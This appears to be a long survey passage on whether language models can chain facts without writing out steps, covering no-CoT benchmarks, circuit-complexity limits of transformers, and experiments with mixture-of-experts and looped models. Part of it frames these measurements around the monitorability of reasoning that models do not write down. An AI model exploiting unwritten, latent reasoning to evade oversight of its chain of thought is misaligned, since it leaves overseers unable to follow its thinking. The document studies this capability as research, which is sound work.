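Gemini's result on the harder question overstates its ability. On a set of similar questions, Gemini scored 36% with filler, and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3% with the question repeated. Gao's easier question also needs only two parallel lookups and an addition, so a model's result on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles chains in which one fact leads to the next.

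### What newer models can do without writing

Safety researchers want to know how much a model can do without a chain of thought, because nobody can monitor reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving problems that take a person about three minutes. That time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The equivalent measure for software tasks with written reasoning has doubled about twice as often. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Some of their benchmarks also test factual recall, so part of the progress without a chain of thought may come from models knowing more.

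GPT-6 Astra improved much faster than this trend. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani wrote 24 prompts, mostly new multi-step questions, and gave each at least 20 times to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens in any of the answers. Four of the questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one who gave his name to the airport of a certain capital city, and each version identified that city less directly:

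| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage chains of four or five steps that include a fairly obscure fact, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was small and informal, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* also reports that Astra scored 100% on a lookup test with up to ten steps, where GPT-5.5 scored 63%. That score may not carry over to recalled facts, since following a chain in a supplied table is much easier.

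Astra's improvement may not come from size. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reports that the model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it go over a problem several times before answering. That would make it a looped transformer, though Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, treats the details of its architecture as rumour. Subramani suspects that looping gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, even if its total serial depth is less than twice GPT-4's. If so, a model that works out "Lennon" too late to look up his wife on one pass could look her up on the next.

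OpenAI says Astra does better because it is more intelligent, not because of recurrence. Subramani objects that this doesn't really explain the improvement, because some specific mechanism must allow the additional lookups. If that mechanism is recurrence, Astra is evidence for the architecture explanation. But outsiders can't separate the effects of recurrence from those of size and training.

### Models trained on invented facts

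Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model can check which facts appeared together in its training data. Researchers get around this by training models on made-up facts.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on fictional facts. Both models could combine two of these facts in a written chain of thought. Without one, they succeeded only if the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt, and failed completely if they had learned the facts from separate documents. GPT-4o was one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, so general capability did not solve the problem.

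*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí et al., 2026) controlled all of pretraining. The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. The training text described every person in a separate biography. For an "exposed" group, it also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of a person's friend. People in the "unexposed" group never appeared in such a combination, even as somebody's friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested them on the remaining quarter and the whole unexposed group.

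Model size made no difference for the unexposed people. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters got 93% to 94% of single facts right, but only 1% of two-step questions. Karmim and colleagues tried nine kinds of additional training text, and none raised the two-step score for these people above 2%. For the exposed people, the best mixture raised the two-step score to 76% in a small GPT-2 model and 78% in a Llama-style model of the same size.

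Combined text that named the friend as well as the friend's birthday left two-step scores at 2%, so in this experiment, seeing worked-out chains did not teach a model to do the same steps without writing them out. In the GPT-2 model, combined text that left out the friend's name raised scores to 54%, or 71% when it was in a structured data format.

But even the successful models' score of 78% may reflect recall more than reasoning. Models trained on text that omits the friend's name could simply learn to associate a person directly with a birthday. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that their models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts. Even for the exposed people, scores on three-step questions stayed at 1% to 2%.

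Karmim and colleagues argue that larger models would fail too, because adding parameters can't supply a missing training signal. But their test covers only a sixfold range of sizes, and every score is close to zero, so it can't rule out that the ability appears in a model a thousand times as large.

### How much practice does a small model need?

A small model can learn a more general skill if it practises enough. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 on facts about invented people, such as who somebody's instructor is. They added questions that chained these facts together, then tested the model on chains it hadn't seen. With 100 people to start from and 20 relations to choose from at each step, there are 100 × 20ᵏ possible questions with k steps. The table shows how many training questions were enough for a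 score above 80%:

| Steps | Possible questions | Enough for training | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

Each additional step required ten times as many training questions, but these made up half as large a share of all possible questions. After training on an eighth of the four-step questions, the model correctly answered every unseen one it was tested on, which it couldn't have done by memorising the training questions.

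The number of combinations was the main reason for the growth in required data. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough for four-step chains. Training on shorter chains first also cut the number of four-step questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. Models with up to 770 million parameters still needed more data for longer chains.

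Yao and colleagues found that the model looked up the middle answers one after another, with the earliest steps in the lowest layers. They also proved that, if what the model attends to doesn't depend on the starting person, the number of layers L must in the worst case satisfy

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits per internal number, d is the width of the model and H is the number of attention heads in each layer. The bound grows with the number of steps but is very loose. The smallest GPT-2 has d = 768 and H = 12, so with 16-bit numbers the denominator is about 1.2 million. The formula therefore doesn't explain why models struggle with four steps.

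Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, asked how many parameters silent reasoning needs. They trained models on networks of invented facts and tested them on missing facts that followed from the others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. For each network, there was a smallest model size that achieved the best result, which larger models could match but not beat. When trained for too long, the larger models overfitted, getting better at the training facts and worse at the missing ones.

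The necessary model size rose with the complexity of the network, which Wang and colleagues measured by how much information a random walk through it produces. A model needed about 124 parameters per bit, or about 0.008 bits of reasoning per parameter. A parameter can store about two bits of facts, roughly 250 times as much, though they caution that the two figures are based on different measures of information. They replaced all names with random numbers, and a model might need fewer parameters with real names.

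When Wang and colleagues added more facts to the network, both the best achievable score and the model size needed to reach it went up. This supports a limited version of the resource explanation, in which more parameters help as long as the data contain more structure to learn.

### Do these findings conflict?

Few articles probably connect Tesla's age at death with the periodic table, yet Gemini 3 Pro often makes such connections. Karmim's models could not combine two simple facts about an unexposed person. Both results make sense if a model can combine facts in ways it hasn't seen, but only when it has seen the people or things involved in other combinations.

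The experiment by Yao and colleagues fits this idea. Each person at the start of a chain appeared in about 200 two-step training questions, and the model learned to answer other questions about the same people. Ordinary text could give similar training on well-known subjects, since writers often skip a middle step, for example by mentioning a president's wife without naming the president. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents have this effect.

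Such exposure could also explain why models do much better when the middle answer is a country than when it is a year. The evidence from Greenblatt's test is mixed, though. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, but Gemini fell from 60% to 53%.

GPT-4 scored 9.7% although its training text must have contained plenty of such combinations, so exposure to ordinary text was not enough. Something else improved between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, though not necessarily size. Press and colleagues compared models of different sizes within one family, so their result is better evidence about scale, but those models were much older and weaker.

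The small experiments may also be a poor guide to large models. Balesni and colleagues did test a large model, GPT-4o, but they taught it the new facts by fine-tuning. Models seem to combine such facts much less successfully than facts from pretraining, so GPT-4o's failure may reflect how it learned the facts more than its ability to combine facts.

The exposure explanation therefore has good support in small models, where the right training text made more difference than a sixfold increase in size. It is less certain that exposure teaches a model to combine facts in general, so the architecture explanation remains possible.

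### What written steps do to the gap

Writing out the steps removes most of the difficulty. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name becomes part of its input, and the search for his wife can start again at the first layer. This turns a two-step question into two single-fact questions. Press and colleagues found that a chain of thought narrowed the compositionality gap. They improved on this with self-ask, in which the model writes and answers follow-up questions before answering the original one. Using a search engine to answer the follow-up questions raised accuracy further.

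This only works if the model writes down the relevant connection. When Gemini and DeepSeek gave numbered reasons for walking to a car wash, they left out that the car had to be there. Unlike the *Imagine* question, many everyday questions don't make the necessary steps obvious.

A model can also write the right steps and still give the wrong answer. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models multi-step questions along with all the facts they needed. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to say which film had the older director, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. It correctly wrote that the director of *Moonstruck* was older, then answered "Please Give".

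People checked all 2,598 responses and found 145 in which every step had support but the reasoning did not establish the answer. In 69 of these, the model reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave a different one, as Qwen3-8B did. In another 51, it pursued the wrong question, and in the remaining 25, its reasoning was incomplete. Chu and colleagues reduced such errors by training models on pairs of examples in which changing the evidence, the question or the reasoning had to change what followed.

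## Which limits come from the transformer architecture itself?

A model that doesn't write out its reasoning steps has to do them all in one forward pass, where the number of layers limits how many steps can each build on the one before. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but neither a longer prompt nor wider layers raise that limit.

This limit certainly exists, but it is less clear which problems it rules out and whether it causes models' actual failures. Computer scientists had answered much of the first question by studying circuits, before language models existed.

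### Circuits with a fixed depth

A circuit in this sense is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an answer. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to answer. Theorists ask how depth and the number of gates must grow with the input length n, and they sort problems into classes accordingly. Two classes matter here:

- **TC⁰** is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length. The number of gates may grow as a power of n, and each gate can read any number of bits. Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A majority gate lets the circuit count in a single step.
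- **NC¹** is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate reads at most two bits but the depth can grow with the logarithm of n. A circuit for a million bits then needs only about twice the depth of one for a thousand.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains further problems, but this is a conjecture.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a TC⁰ circuit can reproduce a transformer's forward pass if the number of layers doesn't grow with the input length n and the model calculates with numbers of about log n bits. That is roughly enough bits to number every position in the text, since 20 bits can label a million positions. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical, so more exact arithmetic would not remove the limit.

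Fixed depth doesn't rule out sorting a list, adding up many numbers or multiplying two long numbers, because all three tasks are in TC⁰. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the transformers that Dziri and colleagues tested failed at long multiplication.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the transformer's ability to process all positions at once, which is also what makes it practical to train. They expect similar limits in any architecture suited to training at massive scale. If they are right, replacing the transformer with another highly parallel architecture would not help.

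### Five books and a list of swaps

Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order A B C D E. A prompt lists n swaps, each of which exchanges the books in two places, and the model has to give the final order. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives B C A D E. The same two swaps in the opposite order give C A B D E. So the model can't just count how often each swap occurs. (Counting is enough for a light switch, because the light's final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even.)

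Going through the list and updating the order after each swap takes n dependent steps. A faster way is to combine neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements in parallel, then combine those in pairs, and so on until one remains. Eight swaps become four rearrangements, then two, then one, in three rounds. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, but slowly enough to put the problem in NC¹.

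David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects through a list of swaps is as hard as any problem in NC¹. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects in one pass for lists of every length. With only four objects, a fixed number of layers would be enough.

The conjecture that the two classes differ still appears to be open. In September, He, Fan and colleagues still assumed in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) that tracking five objects is hard for fixed-depth circuits. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but these proofs concern circuits that only add and multiply. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional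 classes.

Even widely held conjectures in this field can be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many earlier theorems assumed. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the VP ≠ VNP proofs then raised it to 96%. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, the limit on tracking books would disappear, at least in theory.

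### What a wider layer buys

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved a limit that needs no such conjecture in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). It concerns function composition, which means looking up one thing in order to look up another. Imagine a prompt with two tables, one listing the home towns of n people and the other the mayors of n towns. The question is who the mayor of Anna's town is. A single transformer layer must get some such questions wrong if

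H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of attention heads, d is how many numbers each head returns and p is the number of bits in each.

The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to write down the table of mayors, which has n entries of log₂ n bits each. The left-hand side is the most information the layer can collect about that table. When the layer starts processing the question, it has Anna's name but not her town, so it can't select the relevant mayor and would need to collect the whole table.

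These are the table sizes beyond which one layer must sometimes fail, with 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number. The first row matches the heads of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model:

| Heads | Bits the layer can collect | Largest table not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 57,792 | about 4,700 rows |
| 56 | 115,584 | about 8,800 rows |
| 280 | 577,920 | about 38,000 rows |

Ten times as many heads let a model process more possibilities at once, which allows a table about eight times as long. Adding a layer is far more efficient, because a later layer can look up the mayor once an earlier one has found the town.

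Chen, Peng and Wu extended the argument in 2024 to models with L layers that must follow a chain of L lookups. As Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, explains, their theorem guarantees failure when

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. This is the first such result for several layers that rests on no unproven conjecture, but it has no practical force. Kurtulush calculated how long a prompt would have to be before the theorem ruled anything out for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The answer is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

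Neither theorem explains why models struggle with questions like the one about Lennon's wife. Both theorems concern tables in the prompt, but the models mainly struggled to recall the second fact from their parameters.

### What written steps restore

A model that can write can easily track the books by writing the new order after each swap, so that each pass has to apply only one swap to the latest order. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) works out how much such writing adds to what a transformer can compute. The last two rows of the table assume a slight change to how transformers normalise their internal numbers.

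| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| About n | Any task that needs one reading of the input and a fixed number of possible states, such as tracking the books |
| Any power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of n |

The class in the last row, P, contains most of what people use computers for. A fixed number of layers therefore severely limits a model only if it must answer at once. If it can write out intermediate steps first, the limit is how many steps it can take.

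Writing out those steps can take a lot of computation and memory. Suppose a model the size of GPT-3 tracks 1,000 swaps and uses 10 tokens to write each new order. It has to run 10,000 passes in sequence, with about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations in total, and its stored attention values take up 47 gigabytes. More chips can provide the memory, but they can't run the steps in parallel, because each step depends on the one before. Writing out the steps therefore turns part of the architectural limit into a limit on computation and working memory, which fits the resource explanation.

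He and colleagues proved a partial converse. If someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, the model's accuracy can't exceed that of the best fixed-depth circuit. Filler is text of this kind, so the gains Greenblatt measured with it must have come from parallel work, such as considering several candidate answers at once.

A model can also do some of the serial work without writing it out, if it applies the same layers repeatedly before each token. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, worked out the exchange rate. They showed how a looped transformer can imitate a computer that runs for t steps and uses s cells of memory. With L loops per token, it needs

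- a context window of about s / L tokens
- about t × s^(1/k) / L written tokens

where k is a whole number chosen in advance. A larger k requires more attention heads, and L can't be much larger than s^(1/k).

For example, if k is 2 and a program runs for a million steps in 10,000 cells, then, ignoring constant factors, a model without loops would need a window of 10,000 tokens and would write 100 million tokens. With 100 loops per token, it would need a window of 100 tokens and would write one million. But the smaller window saves less memory than it seems to, because the model stores separate values for each loop, and together they still hold all 10,000 cells.

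Zhou and Lu ran no experiments, and their proof assumes that the model starts with the right values already in memory. They also suspect that such a model would be hard to train. Ordinary pretraining corrects only the tokens a model writes, so it would give no direct guidance on the 99 steps between one token and the next.

### Deeper models and problems that resist parallel hardware

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. These can track the books and determine whether two points in a network are connected. For problems like these, the number of layers needed grows much more slowly than the number of written steps. Going from a thousand swaps to a million would take about twice as many layers, but a thousand times as many written steps.

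Some problems probably need far more serial work than that. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that parts of mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making consist of steps that each need the result of the one before, so parallel hardware can't speed them up much. To predict where a set of colliding balls will end up, for instance, one generally has to work out the first collision before the second. On this view, scaling up only parallel computation will bring little progress on such problems, and models also need more steps in sequence.

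The hypothesis rests on another conjecture, that some problems in P have no fast parallel solution. It also applies to whole families of problems, and a particular problem may have a shortcut. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple formula that gives any move directly from its number, so a solver could work out move 200 without the first 199. The puzzle looks serial because each move starts from the position the last one left, but that appearance can't by itself explain why models' accuracy collapsed at eight disks.

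If the hypothesis is correct, it hardly counts against transformers in particular, because people and conventional programs would have to work through the same steps. A transformer can also do this by writing the steps out, though each token it writes requires a full forward pass.

### Measuring the limit in small models

He and colleagues tested the theory on a version of the book problem. They used only the 60 arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. They trained small transformers from scratch to give the final arrangement without writing anything. During training, the models received the correct arrangement after every move, so they didn't lack guidance. The table shows how many moves they could follow before they lost track:

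| Layers | Moves tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Longer lists did not change these numbers much, as expected if depth was the limit. The models followed many more moves than they had layers, so they must have combined moves in parallel. Each time the number of layers doubled, the models could track almost four times as many moves.

Four-layer models that wrote down the arrangement after each move got every list right, up to the maximum of 128 moves. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, no better than guessing. Results were similar for models also trained with reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that the models needed the content of the written steps to answer correctly, at least on this task.

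### The August 2026 study of ordinary problems

Kurtulush looked for the same limit in standard tests. Three open models (Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) answered 800 problems from each of four tests, and 164 programming problems. The models answered under two conditions: directly, within 32 tokens for most tests and 64 for the MATH competition problems, or with up to 2,048 tokens to reason first. Kurtulush preregistered the hypotheses, but some results for one model were already in by then.

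The table shows how the largest model did on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, according to how many calculations each problem needs:

| Calculations | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2 to 3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4 to 6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Writing out the steps almost removed the effect of problem length. The last row covers only 14 problems, but MATH showed the same pattern. As MATH problems got longer, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 15.4% for direct answers but stayed between 82% and 89% with written steps.

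When answering directly, without written steps, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 39.9% on GSM8K and 31.9% on MATH, compared with 23.1% and 16.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model also has 64 layers instead of 28, so the gain could come from depth, more parameters or both. Writing out the steps still raised each model's score by more than 50 percentage points on both tests.

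Written steps added at most 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge (unrelated to Chollet's puzzles), two multiple-choice tests that depend mainly on knowledge. The programming results are harder to use because Kurtulush gives the largest model's direct score as 62%, but the breakdown by depth implies about 16%.

To check for memorisation, Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K experiment with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the problems. Writing out the steps still improved accuracy by 60 to 65 points, and Kurtulush concludes that the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from remembered answers. But the largest model kept 96% of its GSM8K accuracy when it wrote out its steps and only 76% when it answered directly, which suggests that it relied more on memory when answering directly.

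Even if memory played no part, the limit might not come from the architecture. Training text usually shows the working for a maths problem, so models get little practice at solving one without writing out the steps. Kurtulush also acknowledges that the two conditions differ in total computation, so the results would fit equally well if models simply benefited from more computation. The measure of depth is also approximate, because Kurtulush counted calculations or equations. When a second model classified the problems by the type of computation they need, its labels often differed from the study's.

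### Possible in theory, missing in practice

Theorems about circuits describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A problem with eight calculations has a fixed size, so a model with enough layers could solve it in one pass. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) noted that such results are hard to match to real models, and that even models that count as shallow may have hundreds of layers.

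Without written steps, Qwen3 models track far fewer moves than their depth might allow. As a rough calculation, Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so if each round of combining moves in pairs took five layers, the model could fit 12 rounds into one pass, enough to track 4,096 moves. He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models the 60-arrangement problem, described as rotations of an object, with a list of what every rotation does. Without written steps, no model scored above 3%, even with only four moves.

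Training often fails to find solutions that the architecture allows. He and colleagues gave their small models another tracking problem, with 60 possible states, that a fixed-depth circuit can solve at any length. Without writing down intermediate states, the models got only a quarter of the long lists right. In another experiment with the five objects, models that wrote down only some of the intermediate arrangements did no better than chance. Depth is unlikely to explain this, because four-layer models could combine about 30 moves in one pass after a different kind of training.

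The theorems are much better at showing what scale can't do than at explaining today's errors. If the usual conjecture holds, no amount of width or data will let a model of fixed depth track five objects through an arbitrarily long list of moves in one pass. But that limit doesn't explain why Qwen3 fails at four moves. Without written steps, the Qwen3 models did just as badly on the versions that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. They probably had too little training in tracking objects without written steps, or had trouble processing the long description of the rotations, and a model with more layers could fail for the same reasons.

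## What happens when memory and computation are varied separately?

An ordinary, or "dense", transformer uses every parameter to process every token, with about two operations per parameter. A model four times as large can store about four times as many facts and does about four times as much computation per token. If it reasons better, the added memory or the added computation could be the cause.

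Two designs separate these changes. A mixture-of-experts model can grow without doing more computation per token, and a looped transformer can do more computation without growing. (Filler tokens also add computation, but only in parallel.) These are rough figures for a hypothetical model with a billion parameters:

| Change | Parameters | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 2 billion |
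| Dense model four times as large | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| More experts, same number in use | 4 billion | 2 billion |
| Same layers, run four times | 1 billion | 8 billion |

Several researchers have concluded from such experiments that recall depends on storage and reasoning depends on computation. If they are right, adding experts should help a model know more without reasoning better, and looping its layers should help it reason better without knowing more.

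### More experts, same computation

In each layer of a dense transformer, a feed-forward network processes every token after the attention step. A mixture-of-experts layer has many of these networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. If the router picks two of 64 experts, the layer stores 32 times as many expert parameters as it uses for that token. The parameters used for a token are called active.

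*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) trained 12-layer dense and mixture-of-experts models to memorise phone books with 100,000 to 3 million invented entries, and recorded the largest book for which each model got more than 90% of the numbers right. A model's total number of parameters predicted this maximum size, however few of them were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

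They also trained models to find the shortest path between two points in a 50-point network, and tested them on new networks, so memorised answers could not help. Adding experts made little difference to accuracy, which depended mainly on the number of active parameters.

Theory gives some reason to expect both results. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a one-layer dense model needs about n parameters, all active, to memorise n arbitrary labels, while a mixture-of-experts model of width m needs only about √(nm) active parameters. For a billion labels and a width of 1,000, the mixture-of-experts model needs about a million active parameters instead of a billion. For path-finding, Jelassi and colleagues proved that no number of experts can make up for a single layer that is too narrow, because the experts process only the information that attention has already collected, and a narrow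 layer collects too little.

This theorem is about width, and the experiment may be too. It kept the number of layers and active experts fixed, so a model had more active parameters only if its layers were wider. The results therefore can't show whether path-finding needs more operations or just wider layers.

The pattern was similar in language models trained on about 65 billion tokens. General-knowledge scores tracked total parameters, while on commonsense and maths tests, mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models with the same total. But when Jelassi and colleagues compared models that predicted held-out text equally well, the two designs did about equally well on reasoning. The mixture-of-experts models did so with fewer active parameters, so their extra storage probably helped somewhat with reasoning too.

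### When extra experts make maths worse

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, varied the design more systematically. Their models all had 16 layers, but the width was 512, 1,024 or 2,048, each layer had 8 to 256 experts, and each token used 2 to 16 experts per layer. All were trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them from mathematical texts.

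Adding experts steadily reduced the training loss and raised scores on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. But on the maths benchmark GSM8K and on GSM-Plus, a variant that tests robustness, the loss on the correct answers first fell and then rose as the number of experts grew. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked and then declined.

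The best maths results came at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the experts, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. At the same ratio, models that used more experts per token did better at maths. The decline from adding experts appeared mainly in models with many active parameters, while extra experts still helped models with few.

Nakamura and colleagues tried two ways to improve the models with too many experts. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems, and they had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but neither removed the decline.

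The cause may be too little data for so many experts. With two experts per token, each of 8 experts trains on average on about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens, but each of 256 experts trains on fewer than one billion. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that with more text, the best model for reasoning might have more experts. That result would fit the resource explanation, since data are also a resource.

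Overfitting is another possible cause. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that mixture-of-experts models deteriorate faster than dense ones when their training text repeats, and that this depends on total rather than active parameters. Repetition could explain why extra experts eventually hurt the performance of Nakamura's models on programming tests, since those models had trained on the same Python code four times. But repetition can't be the only cause of overfitting, because Jelassi's larger mixture-of-experts models did especially well on maths problems from their training data compared with new ones, although they had trained on those problems only once.

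Nakamura and colleagues produced a similar divergence between recall and maths by changing the learning rate or the initial parameters while keeping the number of experts fixed, so storage isn't the only thing that can cause it.

### Same parameters, more computation

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared each looped model with two ordinary ones. The smaller one had the same layers but ran them only once, so it had as many parameters but did less computation. The larger one had enough separate layers to match the looped model's computation, so it had more parameters. If the looped model beats the smaller one, extra computation probably helps, as the resource explanation predicts. If it also beats the larger one, something about the design must help, because the larger one does as much computation with more parameters.

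On simple tasks, running one layer repeatedly worked almost as well as using separate layers. A one-layer model adding 32 three-digit numbers was never right. The same layer run 12 times was right 99.6% of the time, and a model with 12 separate layers was always right.

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models with up to a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of general text. The last column of the table shows how much of the difference between the two ordinary models the loops made up:

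| Test | 4 layers, once | 4 layers, six times | 24 separate layers | Difference made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from memory | 1.8% | 6.7% | 11.2% | 52% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 13.8% | 26.2% | 33.9% | 61% |
| Maths word problems | 9.7% | 24.8% | 29.3% | 77% |
| Simple reasoning without facts | 19.4% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 133% |

The last row includes tasks such as following a chain of assignments (if b is 2 and d equals b, what is d?). Loops helped most on these tasks, and the looped model beat the one with 24 separate layers. But loops also more than tripled the score for questions answered from memory. The number of parameters hadn't changed, so the extra computation must have helped the model learn facts or retrieve them.

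The pattern also depends on which layers repeat. When a 12-layer model ran all its layers twice, it made up 37% of the difference on questions answered from memory and far more than 100% on maths. When only the middle layers repeated, with the same parameters and about the same computation, it made up 94% on memory and 62% on maths. The differences were only about three points, so these percentages are imprecise. Still, if computation mainly served reasoning, the choice of layers shouldn't reverse the pattern.

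### Two bits per parameter

Quiz questions measure storage only indirectly. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured it in bits. They trained models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on biographies of up to 500,000 invented people, showing them each biography 1,000 times. Because they had chosen the facts at random, they knew how much information each one contained. For example, a random choice among 200 cities contains 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of 50% is missing one bit and has stored the other 6.6.

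The models stored about two bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times, so a model with 10 million parameters stores about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes.

Loops did help with tasks that use stored knowledge. In one task, models had to work out nested sums and products in arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, without writing any steps. They had to remember the rules of this arithmetic and apply them in the right order. These are the scores on the longest expressions:

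| Separate layers | Run once | Looped to a depth of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 34.8% | – |

A model with three layers run four times did far better than one with 12 separate layers, using the same computation and about a quarter of the parameters. This is evidence that the looped design itself helps. However, the 12-layer model scored 94.4% on somewhat shorter expressions, so it might have caught up with more training.

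Zhu and colleagues also tested models on three-step questions about invented people, a task from Yao and colleagues' study of how much training data small models need. Models with more loops learned to answer them from fewer training questions.

The same group trained full language models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and on most tests they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion. But they run their layers four times, so they do roughly as much computation per token as ordinary models with 5.6 and 10.4 billion parameters. Computation can therefore substitute for parameters, but these comparisons don't show that repeating the same layers achieves more per operation than using separate ones.

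### What a loop is worth

For that, one needs models that do equal amounts of computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models that each ran 20 layers per token. Some had 20 separate layers, and others repeated a smaller block two, four or eight times. The researchers fitted a scaling law in which a block run r times counts as r^0.46 separate blocks:

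effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop

The exponent would be 1 if loops were as good as separate layers and 0 if they added nothing. With an exponent of 0.46, running a block four times is equivalent to having about 1.9 separate blocks but takes as much computation as four. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters had the same loss as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

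These figures concern loss on general text. On maths problems and simple reasoning tasks, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models, so they didn't reproduce the advantage Saunshi and colleagues had found. The looped models had as few as 31% of the ordinary models' parameters, so similar scores could mean reasoning needs little storage. But the models may have been too weak at maths for any difference to show. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest testing this by training on text with more reasoning in it.

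The exponent also depends on how the model is designed and trained. It rose to 0.65 with a better way of passing information between loops, and fell to 0.38 with a common shortcut that saves computation by training only on the later loops.

### Loops with added memory

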